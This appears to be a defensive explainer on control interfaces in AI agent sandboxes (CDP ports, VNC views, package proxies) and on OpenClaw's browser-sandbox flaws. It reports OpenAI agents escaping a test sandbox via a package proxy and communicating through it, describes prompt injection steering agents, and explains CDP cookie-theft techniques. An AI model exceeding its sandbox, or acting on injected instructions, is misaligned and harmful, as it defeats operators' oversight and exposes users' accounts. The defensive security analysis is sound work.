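# Security of control interfaces given to AI agents in sandboxes

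## What is a control interface in an agent's sandbox?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, such as by opening web pages, running programs, editing files and sending messages. It uses the result of each step to choose the next. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) defines agentic computing as a model completing a user's task, stated in ordinary language, by calling tools in a loop. Nobody can inspect the resulting program in advance because the model creates it while working on the task. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment (a container, a virtual machine or a restricted process) that limits what the code inside it can reach.

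A control interface is any channel through which a caller can make a sandbox, or a program in it, act, such as a command shell or the port through which a debugger drives a browser. Operators open such channels on purpose, because an agent in a completely closed sandbox could not receive commands or deliver results. The security of a control interface depends on who can send commands through it and how much those commands can do. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and vendors disclosed flaws in several of these interfaces. In July 2026, OpenAI also disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test sandbox through a server that supplied software packages. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) analyses that escape.

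### What a sandbox isolates, and why it needs openings

Sandboxes differ in where they draw the boundary. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, sorts them into three classes. Containers and operating-system controls such as Linux Landlock or macOS Seatbelt confine a program but leave it on the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Some language runtimes enforce the boundary themselves. Virtual machines give each workload its own kernel, which adds a layer between the agent and the host. Any of these can have flaws. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites agents that escaped from containers and virtual machines through misconfigurations and software bugs. Control interfaces raise a different problem, because a caller can misuse one even when the isolation around it works as intended.

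*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the limits a sandbox should impose: a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access, controlled environment variables, and no credentials unless explicitly granted. According to the paper, protection is incomplete if the agent can reach an unrestricted shell, a helper tool that runs outside the sandbox, or an unfiltered channel. The agent system IronClaw has such a gap. It runs a tool inside a WebAssembly runtime when the agent calls the tool directly, but not when the call goes through a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. NemoClaw, another agent system, avoids most of this problem by running the whole agent in a sandbox from the start.

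Many people run agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that most coding-agent users do. The agent then works in the user's own shell, where it can reach their files and passwords.

Sandboxes have openings for practical reasons. In OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents*, typical jobs include working through a directory of documents, installing packages, producing spreadsheets or websites, and running a report preview that a person opens from outside. Each job needs a channel into or out of the sandbox. The documents and packages have to get in, and the preview needs an exposed port, a numbered network endpoint at which a program accepts connections. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats how much to expose as a choice that comes up whenever an agent writes a file, runs a command or calls an outside service.

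### One action from request to effect

The model opens files and clicks buttons only through a separate program, the harness, which passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation of a toolset for the company's Claude models, contains a worked example of this sequence.

Suppose a user asks the agent to open a documentation site and explain how to get started. The harness sends this request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model replies with two structured calls, one to navigate to the site's address and one to read the interactive elements of the page. These calls are only text and have no effect until the part of the harness that Anthropic calls the executor passes them, in order, to the browser through the developer's chosen automation interface. The browser loads the page, and the executor collects the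 results, including a list of links that each have a short label. The harness sends that list back to the model, which can then ask for a click on the link labelled "Getting Started". The cycle repeats until the model replies with a text answer instead of more calls. If one call in a batch fails, the executor skips the later ones and reports them as not executed, because those calls were based on the earlier steps succeeding.

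The model's request therefore passes through two programs, the harness and the service at the far end of the interface, and either could refuse it. Anthropic tells developers to validate inputs in the harness, because the limits written into the tool descriptions reach the model only as guidance and Anthropic's servers do not enforce them. But a check in the harness applies only to requests sent through it. A browser that accepts commands on an open port will carry out a click no matter who sent it, unless the port has its own check.

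OpenAI notes that developers may run the harness inside the sandbox for a prototype, but that this puts the agent's controls within the same boundary as the code the model directs. A harness outside the sandbox can keep audit logs, approvals and sensitive credentials away from that code. However, it has to send commands across the boundary, so the interfaces must be reachable from outside, and developers need to secure the path between the harness and the sandbox.

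### The main kinds of interface

*Tool servers* provide the model with named functions for tasks such as searching a mailbox or querying a database. Many use MCP. A tool server may run inside the sandbox, under the sandbox's limits, or outside it, with its own credentials and network access. The model's request looks much the same in both cases.

*Shells and code runners* accept arbitrary commands, so they can do anything that the user account they run under can do. OpenAI's software for sandboxed agents includes a shell and file editing by default.

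*Browser automation* works through narrower actions, such as loading a page, clicking a link or typing text. Anthropic's browser toolset has 31 such tools, four of which are off by default. One of the four runs JavaScript in a page and another uploads files, and both would widen what a manipulated page could make the model do. The other two read the browser's console and network logs, which bring more page-controlled text to the model and which some automation software cannot supply. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents a related toolset that extends the approach to a whole desktop, using screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

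*Debugging ports* underlie much browser automation. Debuggers and automation tools control Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), and a program that sends CDP commands directly bypasses any limits those tools impose. The hosting company Upstash puts an access token in the CDP address it issues for each sandbox's browser, and warns customers that anyone who has the address gets full control of the browser. That control can include accounts the browser is logged in to. Cloudflare, for example, lets a research assistant return on a later turn to the same remote browser, with its tabs, cookies and login session intact.

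*Live screen views* let a human supervisor watch the agent's desktop and, in many products, take over the mouse and keyboard, often through VNC, a protocol for remote screens. A viewer that accepts input is a control interface in the full sense. For example, Anthropic's reference set-up for computer use runs in a container and opens ports for both viewing and interacting.

*Supporting services* are the control interfaces that operators most easily overlook. One example is a package proxy, an internal server that fetches software packages for machines without internet access. It sits outside the sandbox, and traffic to it is egress (network traffic that leaves the sandbox), so it fits the idea of a control interface less neatly than a shell does. It still belongs in this category because the agent can make it act. GitLab warns that operators tend to judge each permitted destination by the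 data that could leave through it, but an agent that takes over a destination also gains every connection that destination has.

### Who supplies which part

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of four large vendors as of 22 May 2026. All four offered ways to authorise and confine tools, but Ansari found a ready-made sandbox only at OpenAI and classed the other three as giving guidance for customers to implement. Amazon's Bedrock service supplied permission controls and left the sandbox to the customer. Anthropic supplied tool definitions and, for computer use, an example container. The classification of Google seems too strict, since the same comparison records usage quotas for a Google code-execution sandbox. OpenAI's sandbox is ready-made in the sense that its software development kit supplies the program that manages it. The developer still chooses whether the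 workspace runs on a local machine, in a Docker container or at a hosting company.

OpenAI does more of the work in its newer agent service. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, the company runs the harness and the customer chooses one of three arrangements. An agent that needs no files or commands can run without a sandbox. OpenAI can also host the sandbox, creating and managing the machine while the customer sets its packages, files and network access. Or the customer can connect their own laptop, container or server, and is then responsible for starting, reconnecting and stopping it. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes the small program, called the executor, that the customer runs in this last arrangement to carry out the harness's shell, file and tool-server requests on that machine.

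Even when a vendor hosts the sandbox, the customer is responsible for some of its configuration. A sandbox that OpenAI hosts has outbound internet access unless the customer, or a template the customer uses, restricts it. The restricted setting takes a list of up to 100 exact host names. Tool servers that run as local processes inside the hosted sandbox currently require the unrestricted setting, so a customer cannot use them and restrict access at the same time. Anthropic's browser toolset leaves nearly everything to the customer, because the browser and the code that drives it run entirely on the customer's side. The customer chooses the debugging port, the live view and the network rules, and is responsible for them.

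### A research agent in a container

Suppose a company runs a research agent in a Linux container. The agent gathers figures from public websites and writes analyses of them. Its harness runs on a separate server and controls a shell and a Chrome browser in the container, using the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) for the browser. An employee supervises through a live view and steps in when a site asks for a login. Firewall rules let the browser visit public websites, but everything else in the container can connect only to a package proxy on the company's internal network.

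| Interface | Intended caller | What a caller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Harness | Run any program that the container's user account may run |
| CDP port | Harness | Open and read pages, and act on sites where the browser holds a login |
| Live view | Human supervisor | Watch the screen and take over mouse and keyboard |
| Package proxy | Package installers in the container | Make a server outside the sandbox fetch files from the internet |

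The open-source *AIO Sandbox* comes close to this, with a browser with VNC and CDP, a shell, a file system and a code editor in one container. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, a project for running agent sandboxes on server clusters, includes AIO Sandbox among its examples.

### Four possible misusers

**An outsider on the network** needs a port that accepts connections from other machines. Whether a port does so depends first on the bind address, the network address on which the service accepts connections. A service bound to the loopback address (localhost, usually 127.0.0.1) is open only to programs on the same machine. The agent program Clawdbot used this setting by default for a relay that controls the user's Chrome tabs. A service bound to 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on all of the machine's addresses. Railway's *Deploy Sandbox* describes an all-in-one agent sandbox that binds to 0.0.0.0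 so that the hosting company can route public web traffic to it. In the Kubernetes example, users instead reach the sandbox through a forwarded port on their own machine. In the research example, a CDP port open to the internet would let a stranger use every account the supervisor had logged into in that browser. Attackers look for such openings. Fortune (2026) reported that the escaped agent in the July 2026 incident was itself the outsider when it set up a base on a public endpoint that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured.

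**A web page that the agent opens** can attack through its scripts or its text. The scripts run in the browser, inside the sandbox, and can try to contact other services on the same machine. Browsers include the page's origin in some requests, which is the scheme, host and port of the site it came from (such as https, example.com and 443). A service can use the origin to reject requests from unfamiliar sites if its developers wrote that check. The text can contain a prompt injection, an instruction that the agent wrongly follows, as can files and messages. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in which a web page induced the coding agent Devin to publish its own files through a tool for exposing ports. They explain that such text is hard to filter because an agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds while working, such as a tool's documentation, so telling an attack from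 a legitimate instruction depends on where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Anthropic trains its models to resist prompt injection and scans what the browser returns, but still tells customers to keep the model away from sensitive data and actions.

**Another process on the machine** can reach a port that is restricted to loopback. The process might be another user's program, or a malicious package that the agent installed after making up a plausible package name, a risk that *SideKernel* mentions. In the company's container, such a package could connect to the CDP port as easily as the harness can. Abdollahi and colleagues also assume that the host's operating system may be hostile and may collude with the agent. That standard is more demanding for a company that controls its own servers than for one that rents them.

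**The agent itself** is the hardest of the four to keep out because it has legitimate access to the interfaces. A misled agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Someone who writes a web page cannot run commands in the company's container, but instructions injected into the page can trick the agent into running them. Keeping credentials in the harness limits the authority an attacker can exploit this way, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* gives this as a purpose of OpenAI's separation of harness and sandbox.

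An agent can also misuse an interface without an attacker, because an unintended use helps it reach its assigned goal. OpenAI found that its agents had used a package proxy to communicate with one another two months before the July incident. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, concluded in SC Media's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that security boundaries must lie in the infrastructure, outside the agent's reasoning. A password on the CDP port would stop the stranger on the internet and the malicious package if neither could read it, but not the research agent, because its harness supplies the password with every command. The operator therefore has to limit what each of the agent's commands can do.

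## What can someone do with a browser's debugging port?

Anyone who can send commands to Chrome's debugging port, which normally requires no password, can read the pages open in the browser, run scripts in them, copy the cookies that keep its user logged in, and act on websites as that user. The Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) allows this because a debugger needs nearly complete control of the program it examines.

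### From an open port to a command

Google's official documentation, *Chrome DevTools Protocol*, describes how a client connects to the debugging port. When someone starts Chrome with the remote-debugging-port switch, Chrome runs a small web server on the chosen port, often 9222. A client, such as an agent's harness, first sends this server an ordinary web request for the list of tabs. The reply contains each tab's title, web address and identifier, as well as the address of its WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries messages both ways. Another request returns the browser's version and a WebSocket address for the browser as a whole.

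The client connects to one of these addresses and sends commands as short structured messages. CDP groups commands into domains. Page commands load web addresses and take screenshots, DOM commands read a page's structure, and Runtime commands run JavaScript. Chrome answers each command and reports events. When the research agent in the company's container asks to open a statistics site, its harness can send a Page command to load the site and then a DOM or Runtime command to read the text.

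The web server can also open, close and switch tabs on request, without a WebSocket. Chrome has accepted several clients at once since version 63, so an intruder can connect without disconnecting the harness.

### What Chrome checks

The code that serves the port is public in Chromium (2012), the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome. The file has a 2012 copyright date but includes features that Google announced in late 2025. The code makes two checks on who is sending a request. If the request includes a host name, it must be localhost or a numeric address. If a WebSocket request includes an origin, that origin must be on a list supplied when Chrome started.

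Both checks work against web pages because the browser fills in these fields and a page's scripts cannot change them. Other programs can leave the origin out, and Chrome then skips that check. The WebSocket address for the whole browser usually contains a long random identifier, but the server includes it in its reply to the version request, so a program that can reach the port can get everything it needs to connect.

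Chrome's start-up code makes the port accept connections only on the loopback address, so other machines cannot reach it directly (Chromium, 2012). In the research example, the harness runs on a separate server, so the company would have to add a relay that forwards commands into the container. If the relay does not authenticate its callers, any machine that can reach the relay can also reach the port. The agent program OpenClaw had an exposed CDP relay of this kind.

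Most of what an intruder would do through the port is a normal use of CDP, so there is no bug to patch. Chromium's *Chrome DevTools Frontend Security Policy & Threat Model* classes running code in a page as intended behaviour and does not count showing a user's cookies or login tokens in the debugging panels as a vulnerability. The policy covers those panels and not the port, but the panels also use CDP to control pages.

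### Why encrypted cookies are still exposed

After a person logs in, a website sets a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests so that the site recognises the person. Someone who copies the cookie into another browser can often use the account without the password or second login factor, because the site checked both before issuing the cookie. Attack-simulation teams therefore steal cookies to enter services protected by multi-factor authentication, according to *Dough No! Revisiting Cookie Theft* (2025) by Andrew Gomez, a consultant at the security company SpecterOps.

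Chrome encrypts the cookies it stores on disk. On Windows, the operating system used to decrypt them for any program running under the user's account. Google (2024) replaced this in Chrome 127 with App-Bound Encryption, in which a service with system privileges records which application encrypted the data and decrypts it only for that application. To decrypt the cookies, malware running as the user now has to gain system privileges or inject code into Chrome.

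A CDP client can get Chrome's cookies without decrypting them itself. Chrome decrypts them so that it can send them to websites, and its request to decrypt passes the identity check because it comes from Chrome. A CDP command then returns the decrypted cookies to whoever is connected to the port, which makes Chrome a confused deputy.

Criminals adopted this method. Writing for Google, Harris (2025) reported in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* that App-Bound Encryption had substantially reduced this type of account hijacking, but that more attackers were now extracting cookies through remote debugging. Harris gave no figures for either trend. The security company Elastic listed the method among the ways infostealers, programs that collect credentials, got round the encryption. Another security company, Red Canary, observed it in newer versions of the remote-access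 program Remcos, which opened the browser window off-screen where the user would not notice it.

Newer defences tie a login session to the user's device, so a copied cookie is harder to use elsewhere. They do not stop someone who controls the browser on that device. *Return of the Cookie Monster* (Gomez, 2026) presents a CDP toolkit that can load pages through the victim's logged-in browser and stream them to the attacker, so websites receive the requests from the victim's own device. The toolkit can also collect browsing history, bookmarks and saved passwords.

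Closing an exposed port ends an intruder's control of the browser, but a cookie the intruder copied may keep working until it expires or the website ends the session. An operator who finds an exposed port should also end the browser's login sessions.

### Using a private pipe instead

Chrome can also receive CDP commands through a pipe, a private channel between programs on the same machine. The program that starts Chrome creates the channel and gives Chrome its ends, so Chrome does not have to open a network port. The code for the pipe, in Chromium (2017), and the code for the port differ in who can connect and what happens afterwards:

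| | Debugging port | Pipe |
|---|---|---|
| How a client connects | Requests the list of tabs, then opens a WebSocket | Has the channel from the moment Chrome starts |
| Who can connect | Any program that can reach the port | The program that started Chrome, or one it shares the channel with |
| When the client disconnects | Chrome keeps running | Chrome closes |
| Access to cookies | All cookies | All cookies |

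A malicious package in the company's container could find an open debugging port by trying likely port numbers. If Chrome used a pipe instead, the package would have no port to connect to, but a program with enough rights to tamper with Chrome or the harness could still take control.

A legitimate client can do as much through the pipe as through the port, and in some respects more. Chromium's pipe code explicitly permits operations labeled unsafe, while the port code has no such permission. Chrome DevTools MCP (also called Chrome DevTools for agents), Google's server for connecting agents to Chrome, offers its tools for managing browser extensions and installing web apps only over a pipe. If the operator has turned those tools on, a misled agent could use them too.

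Pipes are also less convenient. The company's harness is on another server, so a helper program inside the container would have to start Chrome and keep the pipe open. The harness would send commands to the helper, which would need its own way to authenticate callers. Even on one machine, a pipe can take extra programming. Aspire, a .NET project, has its own launcher because the .NET versions it targets had no supported way to pass the pipe to Chrome, according to a comment in *BrowserLogsPipeBrowserProcessLauncher.cs*.

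### Chrome 136 protects the everyday profile

In 2025, Google responded to the cookie thefts by restricting which data a debugger can open. Since version 136, Chrome has ignored the switches for the port and the pipe if they would apply to the default profile directory, which holds the user's everyday cookies and settings. The switches work only with another directory, where Chrome encrypts the data with a different key.

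Malware used to be able to start Chrome with an open debugging port and collect the logins already in the user's profile. The same approach now opens a browser without those logins, so, as Gomez pointed out in 2025, the attacker would have to get the user to log in again.

Some browsers do not have this restriction. Chromium's start-up code applies it only to Google-branded builds on Windows, macOS and Linux, so plain Chromium in an agent's container does not have it. Chrome for Testing, which Google recommends for browser automation, keeps the old behaviour. Microsoft Edge, which shares much of Chrome's code, did not require a separate directory when Gomez wrote about it in August 2025. Organisations that do not need remote debugging can disable it in Chrome through an administrator policy.

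The change does little to protect an agent that already has its own browser profile. If the research agent's supervisor logs in to a website through the live view, the new session cookie goes into the profile that the debugging port exposes. *搞懂 Chrome Remote Debugging*, a Chinese-language guide by the developer Will (2026), advises against using a profile with bank, email or company logins while the port is open. It also quotes Google's warning that any application on the machine can connect and control the browser.

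### Chrome 144 asks the user

A separate profile is inconvenient for a developer who wants an agent to investigate a page behind a login. Google announced in *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) that its tool server can connect to a browser that is already running, provided it is Chrome 144 or later.

The user must first enable remote debugging on a Chrome settings page. Each time the tool server requests a session, Chrome shows a dialog where the user can allow or refuse it. A banner stays on screen during the session to show that automated software controls the browser. The banner's code includes a button that leads back to the settings page, where the user can turn debugging off (Chromium, 2025).

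In this mode Chrome no longer provides the list of tabs or its version over the port. It returns a "not found" error instead, and it accepts a WebSocket connection only after the user approves. Will noticed the difference when Chrome displayed a server address with the usual port number, 9222, but returned this error to a version request. An operator who finds that port open therefore needs to check how Chrome responds, because the number is the same with and without the approval step.

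The dialog lets the user stop an unexpected connection. It does not appear if someone started Chrome with the older port switch, because the switch takes precedence over the approval mode. The user approves the whole connection rather than each action. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* warns that once the user clicks "Allow", the agent can reach all the data in the browser profile, including open tabs, cookies and stored website data. Google recommends the feature only for agents the user trusts.

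The feature is meant to give the agent access to existing logins. Google advertises it as a way to "bypass sandbox limitations" by giving the agent the user's current tabs, extensions and application state. But a trusted agent can follow a prompt injection. If a user approves a session to fix a page layout and the agent then reads a malicious page, the injected text could lead it to open the user's email. Chrome would not require another approval, because the user has already approved the connection.

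### Limiting which websites an agent can open

Developers can reduce this risk by limiting which websites the agent can reach. Google's *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 150)* (June 2026) lists an allowlist and a blocklist among recent additions to Chrome DevTools for agents. The allowlist permits only web addresses that match the developer's patterns and requires Chrome 149 or later. The blocklist refuses matching addresses, whether the agent is opening them directly or another page is loading content from them.

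According to Google's configuration reference, the server can also remove sensitive network headers from what it returns to the agent, and developers can disable the tools that run JavaScript. Both protections are off by default, as are URL restrictions.

An allowlist would suit the company's research agent if the company knows which statistics sites the agent needs. It would be less practical for open-ended research. A blocklist would block only the sites that someone had thought to include. Neither list prevents misuse of an account on a permitted site.

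Google's tool server enforces the restrictions, so a program that connects directly to the debugging port bypasses them. Preventing this would require blocking the program's access to the port or filtering the CDP commands it can send.

### Sandboxed agents still use an open port

The approval dialog needs a person at the browser, and the tool server must be able to find the running copy of Chrome. A sandbox may not meet both conditions. In that case, Google's *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents* tells developers to start Chrome manually with a debugging port and a custom profile. Will recommends the same arrangement for fixed automation environments, including sandboxes. An operator may therefore isolate an agent carefully and still leave its browser open to every program in the sandbox that can reach the port.

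In the company's container, access to the debugging port could also defeat the firewall rule that lets only the browser visit public websites. A malicious package could connect to the port over loopback and make the browser load a page on the attacker's website, with stolen data in the address. The firewall would allow the connection because it comes from the browser. A script that the agent runs in its shell could do the same and would bypass any limits in the harness.

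The company could run the browser in a separate container and let only the harness send it commands. It would then need a relay in front of the debugging port to check who is connecting. Google's tool server can work with such a relay because it can send an access token when it opens a WebSocket connection. Chrome does not check the token itself, so the relay or the hosting company has to do it.

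### Turning on debugging in a running browser

An attacker who already runs code on a computer may be able to open the port despite the Chrome 136 restriction. In August 2026, Gomez published a Windows tool that enables CDP inside a running copy of Chrome or Edge, with the user's existing logins. The attacker needs enough rights on that computer to inject code into the browser, so a malicious web page or someone with only network access cannot use the method.

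Chrome checks the profile when it processes its start-up switches, then calls the internal function that starts the debugging server. Gomez's tool bypasses this check by making the browser call that function directly. Google had already acknowledged in 2024 that code injection could defeat App-Bound Encryption.

Gomez demonstrated the technique but did not report any criminal use of it. The tool has to locate internal parts of the browser that can move when Chrome or Edge updates, so an attacker may need to adapt it to each version. The technique is harder to detect because it does not use the debugging switch, which Gomez had advised defenders to look for in 2025. The 2026 advice is to look for signs that another program is injecting code into the browser, but those signs would not identify CDP in particular.

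An agent with a shell in the company's container can already run code there, and it would not need Gomez's technique because the debugging port is already open. The technique matters more for people who run coding agents on their own Windows computers without a sandbox. If a prompt injection led such an agent to run an attacker's program, that program could run with the user's permissions and might then reach the logins in the user's everyday browser.

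## Why did one product's sandboxed browser need four access fixes?

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant once called Clawdbot, can give its agent a browser in a container. Between February and April 2026, its developers fixed four flaws that gave unintended callers access to that browser. OpenClaw had opened several ways to reach the same browser, each with its own access check or none. The four advisories contain no reports of real attacks.

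### The parts of the browser sandbox

When a user turns on the optional sandboxed browser, OpenClaw runs Chromium in a Docker container while the main program stays on the host computer. OpenClaw's February 2026 code change, *fix(security): harden sandbox browser network defaults*, includes the start-up script that connects the parts inside the container.

A container has its own loopback address, separate from the host's, so OpenClaw cannot reach Chromium's debugging port directly. The script therefore starts a relay that listens on the container's network address and forwards commands to Chromium. Docker connects a port on the host's loopback address to the relay.

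People can watch the browser through noVNC, a web-based viewer that connects to a VNC server in the container. Docker maps the viewer to another loopback port on the host.

The agent's browser tool uses a control bridge, a small web server that runs on the host as part of OpenClaw. The bridge carries out requests, such as opening a tab, through CDP. Since February, it has also had a helper route, a web address that takes a person to the live view.

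### A control bridge without authentication

The bridge checked callers for a token only if the code that started it had supplied one. OpenClaw's *fix(browser): authenticate sandbox browser bridge server* shows that the sandbox's start-up code never did, so the bridge skipped the check and answered every request.

GitHub's *OpenClaw has an authentication bypass in sandbox browser bridge server* (2026) reports that any process on the same machine could open and close tabs through the bridge and get their CDP addresses, which gave it full control of the browser session.

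OpenClaw's developers first changed the start-up code to give the bridge the same token or password that other local browser clients already used. But if OpenClaw failed to create a credential, it logged the error and could still start the bridge without one. According to the security company Miggo, a follow-up change generates a random token when the user has configured no other authentication. The bridge now also won't start without a credential or listen on anything except loopback.

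Adnan Jakati of the security company Praetorian found the flaw. Praetorian's *OpenClaw* (2026) lists an estimated chance of about 0.03% that anyone would exploit it within 30 days.

### A live view without a password

OpenClaw referred to users of the live view as "observers", but the VNC server also accepted mouse and keyboard input. Until version 2026.2.21, the server required no password, so anyone who connected could operate the browser.

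By default, only programs on the host could connect, but GitHub's *OpenClaw's sandbox browser noVNC observer lacked VNC authentication* (2026) notes that an operator might have opened the port more widely or run the browser image without OpenClaw and its loopback setting.

The developers fixed this in two steps. OpenClaw's *fix(sandbox): require noVNC observer password auth* gave each container its own random password and put it in the live-view link so the viewer would connect automatically. Anyone who found the link in a log or browser history would also have the password. OpenClaw's *fix(sandbox): use one-time noVNC observer tokens* then replaced the password in the link with a random token that worked once and expired after five minutes.

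The password was fairly weak because VNC allows only eight characters. OpenClaw first used hexadecimal digits, which gave 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible passwords. OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden sandbox novnc observer flow* later allowed all digits and upper- and lower-case letters, which raised the number to 62⁸, or about 218 trillion.

### The password fix introduced the next flaw

The one-time link needed a web address that could receive the token, so the developers added a helper route to the control bridge. They placed this route ahead of the bridge's authentication check. Because the bridge processes its rules in order, it answered requests for the helper route without authenticating them.

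The fix for the missing password introduced this route. GitHub lists the commit (a recorded code change) that added the route as part of that fix, and GitHub's *Sandbox noVNC helper route exposed interactive browser session credentials* (2026) gives 2026.2.21, the release with the password fix, as the first affected version. The developers may have left the route outside the check for convenience, since clicking a link does not automatically send the bridge's token.

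A caller needed an unused one-time token to use the route. The token contained 24 random bytes, which made it impractical to guess, so an attacker had to obtain a link before its owner used it. The advisory does not mention the token requirement.

OpenClaw put the live-view link in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, so a misled agent could have disclosed the link. The link pointed to the host's loopback address, so the recipient would also have needed a way to make requests from that machine. A successful caller received the VNC password, which remained valid after the token had expired.

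The later change that strengthened the password also cut the token's life to one minute. It moved the password to a part of the web address that browsers do not send to servers, which keeps it out of server logs. But the route still did not require the bridge's authentication, and one of the developers' tests for this change passed only if the route accepted a valid token without a bridge credential. The developers added the authentication requirement in version 2026.4.10.

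### A CDP relay open to other containers

The fourth flaw was in the relay that carries commands from the host to Chromium. It listened on 0.0.0.0, meaning all of the container's addresses, not the host's. OpenClaw opened the corresponding host port only on loopback, so by default no one on the internet could connect through it. But another container on the same Docker network could connect directly to the relay and gain full CDP control of the browser.

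The developers could not solve this by moving the relay to the container's loopback address. Docker delivers connections from the host to the container's network address, so the relay has to listen there.

OpenClaw had already reduced the exposure in February by moving its browser containers from Docker's general network to a dedicated one and adding an optional setting to restrict which addresses could use the relay. Its security audit also began to warn users who stayed on the general network without such a restriction that other containers might reach CDP. But the relay still accepted connections from any address by default, and browser containers for different agents could share the dedicated network, so an attacker who took over one container might still have reached another agent's browser.

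GitHub's *Sandbox browser CDP relay could expose DevTools protocol on 0.0.0.0* (2026) says that OpenClaw's April fix restricts which addresses can connect by default and allows broad access only if the operator configures it. This keeps out other containers, but it does not distinguish between programs on the host. If a malicious program connected through the host port, Docker would probably make its connection appear to come from the same address as OpenClaw's own. The advisory does not mention a password that would distinguish the two connections.

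### How reach affects the severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10 by how easy they are to exploit and how much harm they allow. The scores below use version 4.0. The maintainers' scores come from their advisories, and the others come from the public CVE catalogue, which gives each flaw an identifying number.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Maintainers' score | CVE record's score | Fix |
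|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control bridge without authentication (CVE-2026-28468) | 2026.1.29-beta.1 to before 2026.2.14 | High, no 4.0 score | 8.5 | Bridge always requires a token or password |
| Live view without a password (CVE-2026-32064) | Before 2026.2.21 | 8.5 | 8.5 | Password for each container and one-time links |
| Helper route outside the bridge's authentication (CVE-2026-43575) | 2026.2.21 to before 2026.4.10 | 6.9 | 9.2 | Route requires the bridge's authentication |
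| CDP relay on all container addresses (CVE-2026-43581) | Before 2026.4.10 | 7.5 | 9.0 | Relay restricts callers' addresses by default |

Under CVSS, the bridge and the missing VNC password count as local flaws, because the attacker must already be able to run something on the machine. The relay counts as an adjacent-network flaw, because the attacker must be on the same limited network, which can be a virtual one such as Docker's. Only flaws that someone can exploit from a distant network get the highest rating for reach.

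The older CVSS 3.1 formula scores a flaw as more severe when attackers can reach it from farther away. It multiplies the ease of attack by 0.55 for a local flaw, 0.62 for one reachable from an adjacent network and 0.85 for one reachable over wider networks. The missing VNC password scored 7.7 as a local flaw. If nothing else changed, it would score 8.1 with adjacent access and 9.1 with network access.

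A flaw rated as local can still cause serious harm. GitHub describes the unauthenticated bridge as exposed only on localhost but still allowing full compromise of the browser session. A malicious package that an agent installed can act as a local attacker. Web pages can sometimes reach loopback services too, as happened with ClawJacked, a flaw in another OpenClaw component.

Assessors who agreed on the relay's reach rated its severity differently. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35595* (2026) repeats the score of 7.5 given by the maintainers, who assumed that the attacker already has some privileges and can harm only the affected system. NVD's *CVE-2026-43581* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a score of 9.0 from the security company VulnCheck, which assumed that the attacker needs no privileges and could go on to harm other systems.

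The scores for the helper route are harder to justify. The maintainers rated the harm as low, while OSV's *CVE-2026-43575* (2026) lists a score based on high harm. Both scores are based on the route being reachable over a network, but in the February code the bridge could listen only on loopback, so remote access would have required the operator to forward the port.

On a default installation, the unauthenticated bridge (CVE score 8.5) was a more urgent problem than the helper route (9.2), because any local process could use the bridge immediately, while the helper route required a fresh token. An operator who patched in order of CVE score would have fixed the helper route first.

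### Why updating OpenClaw was not enough

Updating OpenClaw replaced the program on the host, including the control bridge. It did not replace the script that started the VNC server, because that script was stored in the browser's Docker image, the saved template of files from which Docker creates containers. GitHub therefore told users to rebuild the image and recreate their browser containers to get the password fix.

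Users had to both rebuild the image and recreate the container to close off the live view. Recreating the container from the old image would have set a password, but the old script did not read that setting and would have started the VNC server without a password. A user who rebuilt the image but kept the old container would still have been running the old script.

OpenClaw could find outdated containers because it labelled each one with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the container's settings and a security version. The password fix changed the security version, so the hashes of older containers no longer matched. The February network change extended the warnings in the security audit, and its documentation told users how to recreate outdated containers.

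According to OpenClaw's release notes, version 2026.4.10 recreates a browser container when its security fingerprint changes, which the developers added to stop the browser from hanging at start-up. The same version fixed the relay, and the advisory for that flaw lists upgrading as the only step for users. In the February code, the same script started the relay and the VNC server, so users with an old image may have needed to rebuild it for this fix as well.

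### Several doors to one browser

By April, OpenClaw was protecting access to one browser with a bridge credential, a VNC password, one-time link tokens and an address restriction. The developers had added these protections separately. The bridge credential didn't protect the VNC server, nor did the VNC password protect the CDP relay, so an attacker could get in through whichever was still open.

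The protections were easy to leave out because they were optional. The bridge worked without a token, the VNC server without a password and the relay without an address restriction. Users would not have noticed a problem, because the browser still worked as expected. OpenClaw changed the bridge so that it refuses to start without a credential, which is a better design because a developer who forgets to supply one finds out immediately. OpenClaw later made a similar change to a related browser-control server, which could also start without authentication if its set-up failed.

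The product had several interfaces because an agent needs to send structured commands, while a supervisor needs a live view of the screen and control of the mouse. CDP suits the first job and VNC the second, but neither uses the other's system for checking callers. A single access check would have to sit in front of both, and the operator would have to close every port that bypassed it.

The research company's container has the same weakness if its live view and CDP port check callers separately. The company has to account for every port and web address that leads to the browser, including any that a security update adds.

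## Why is listening only on localhost not enough?

Developers often leave a service without a password if it listens only on the loopback address, because other machines cannot connect to it directly. They assume that every program on a computer acts on its user's behalf, but a web browser runs scripts from whatever websites the user opens. When one of those scripts contacts a loopback service, the connection comes from the same machine as a connection from the user's own tools.

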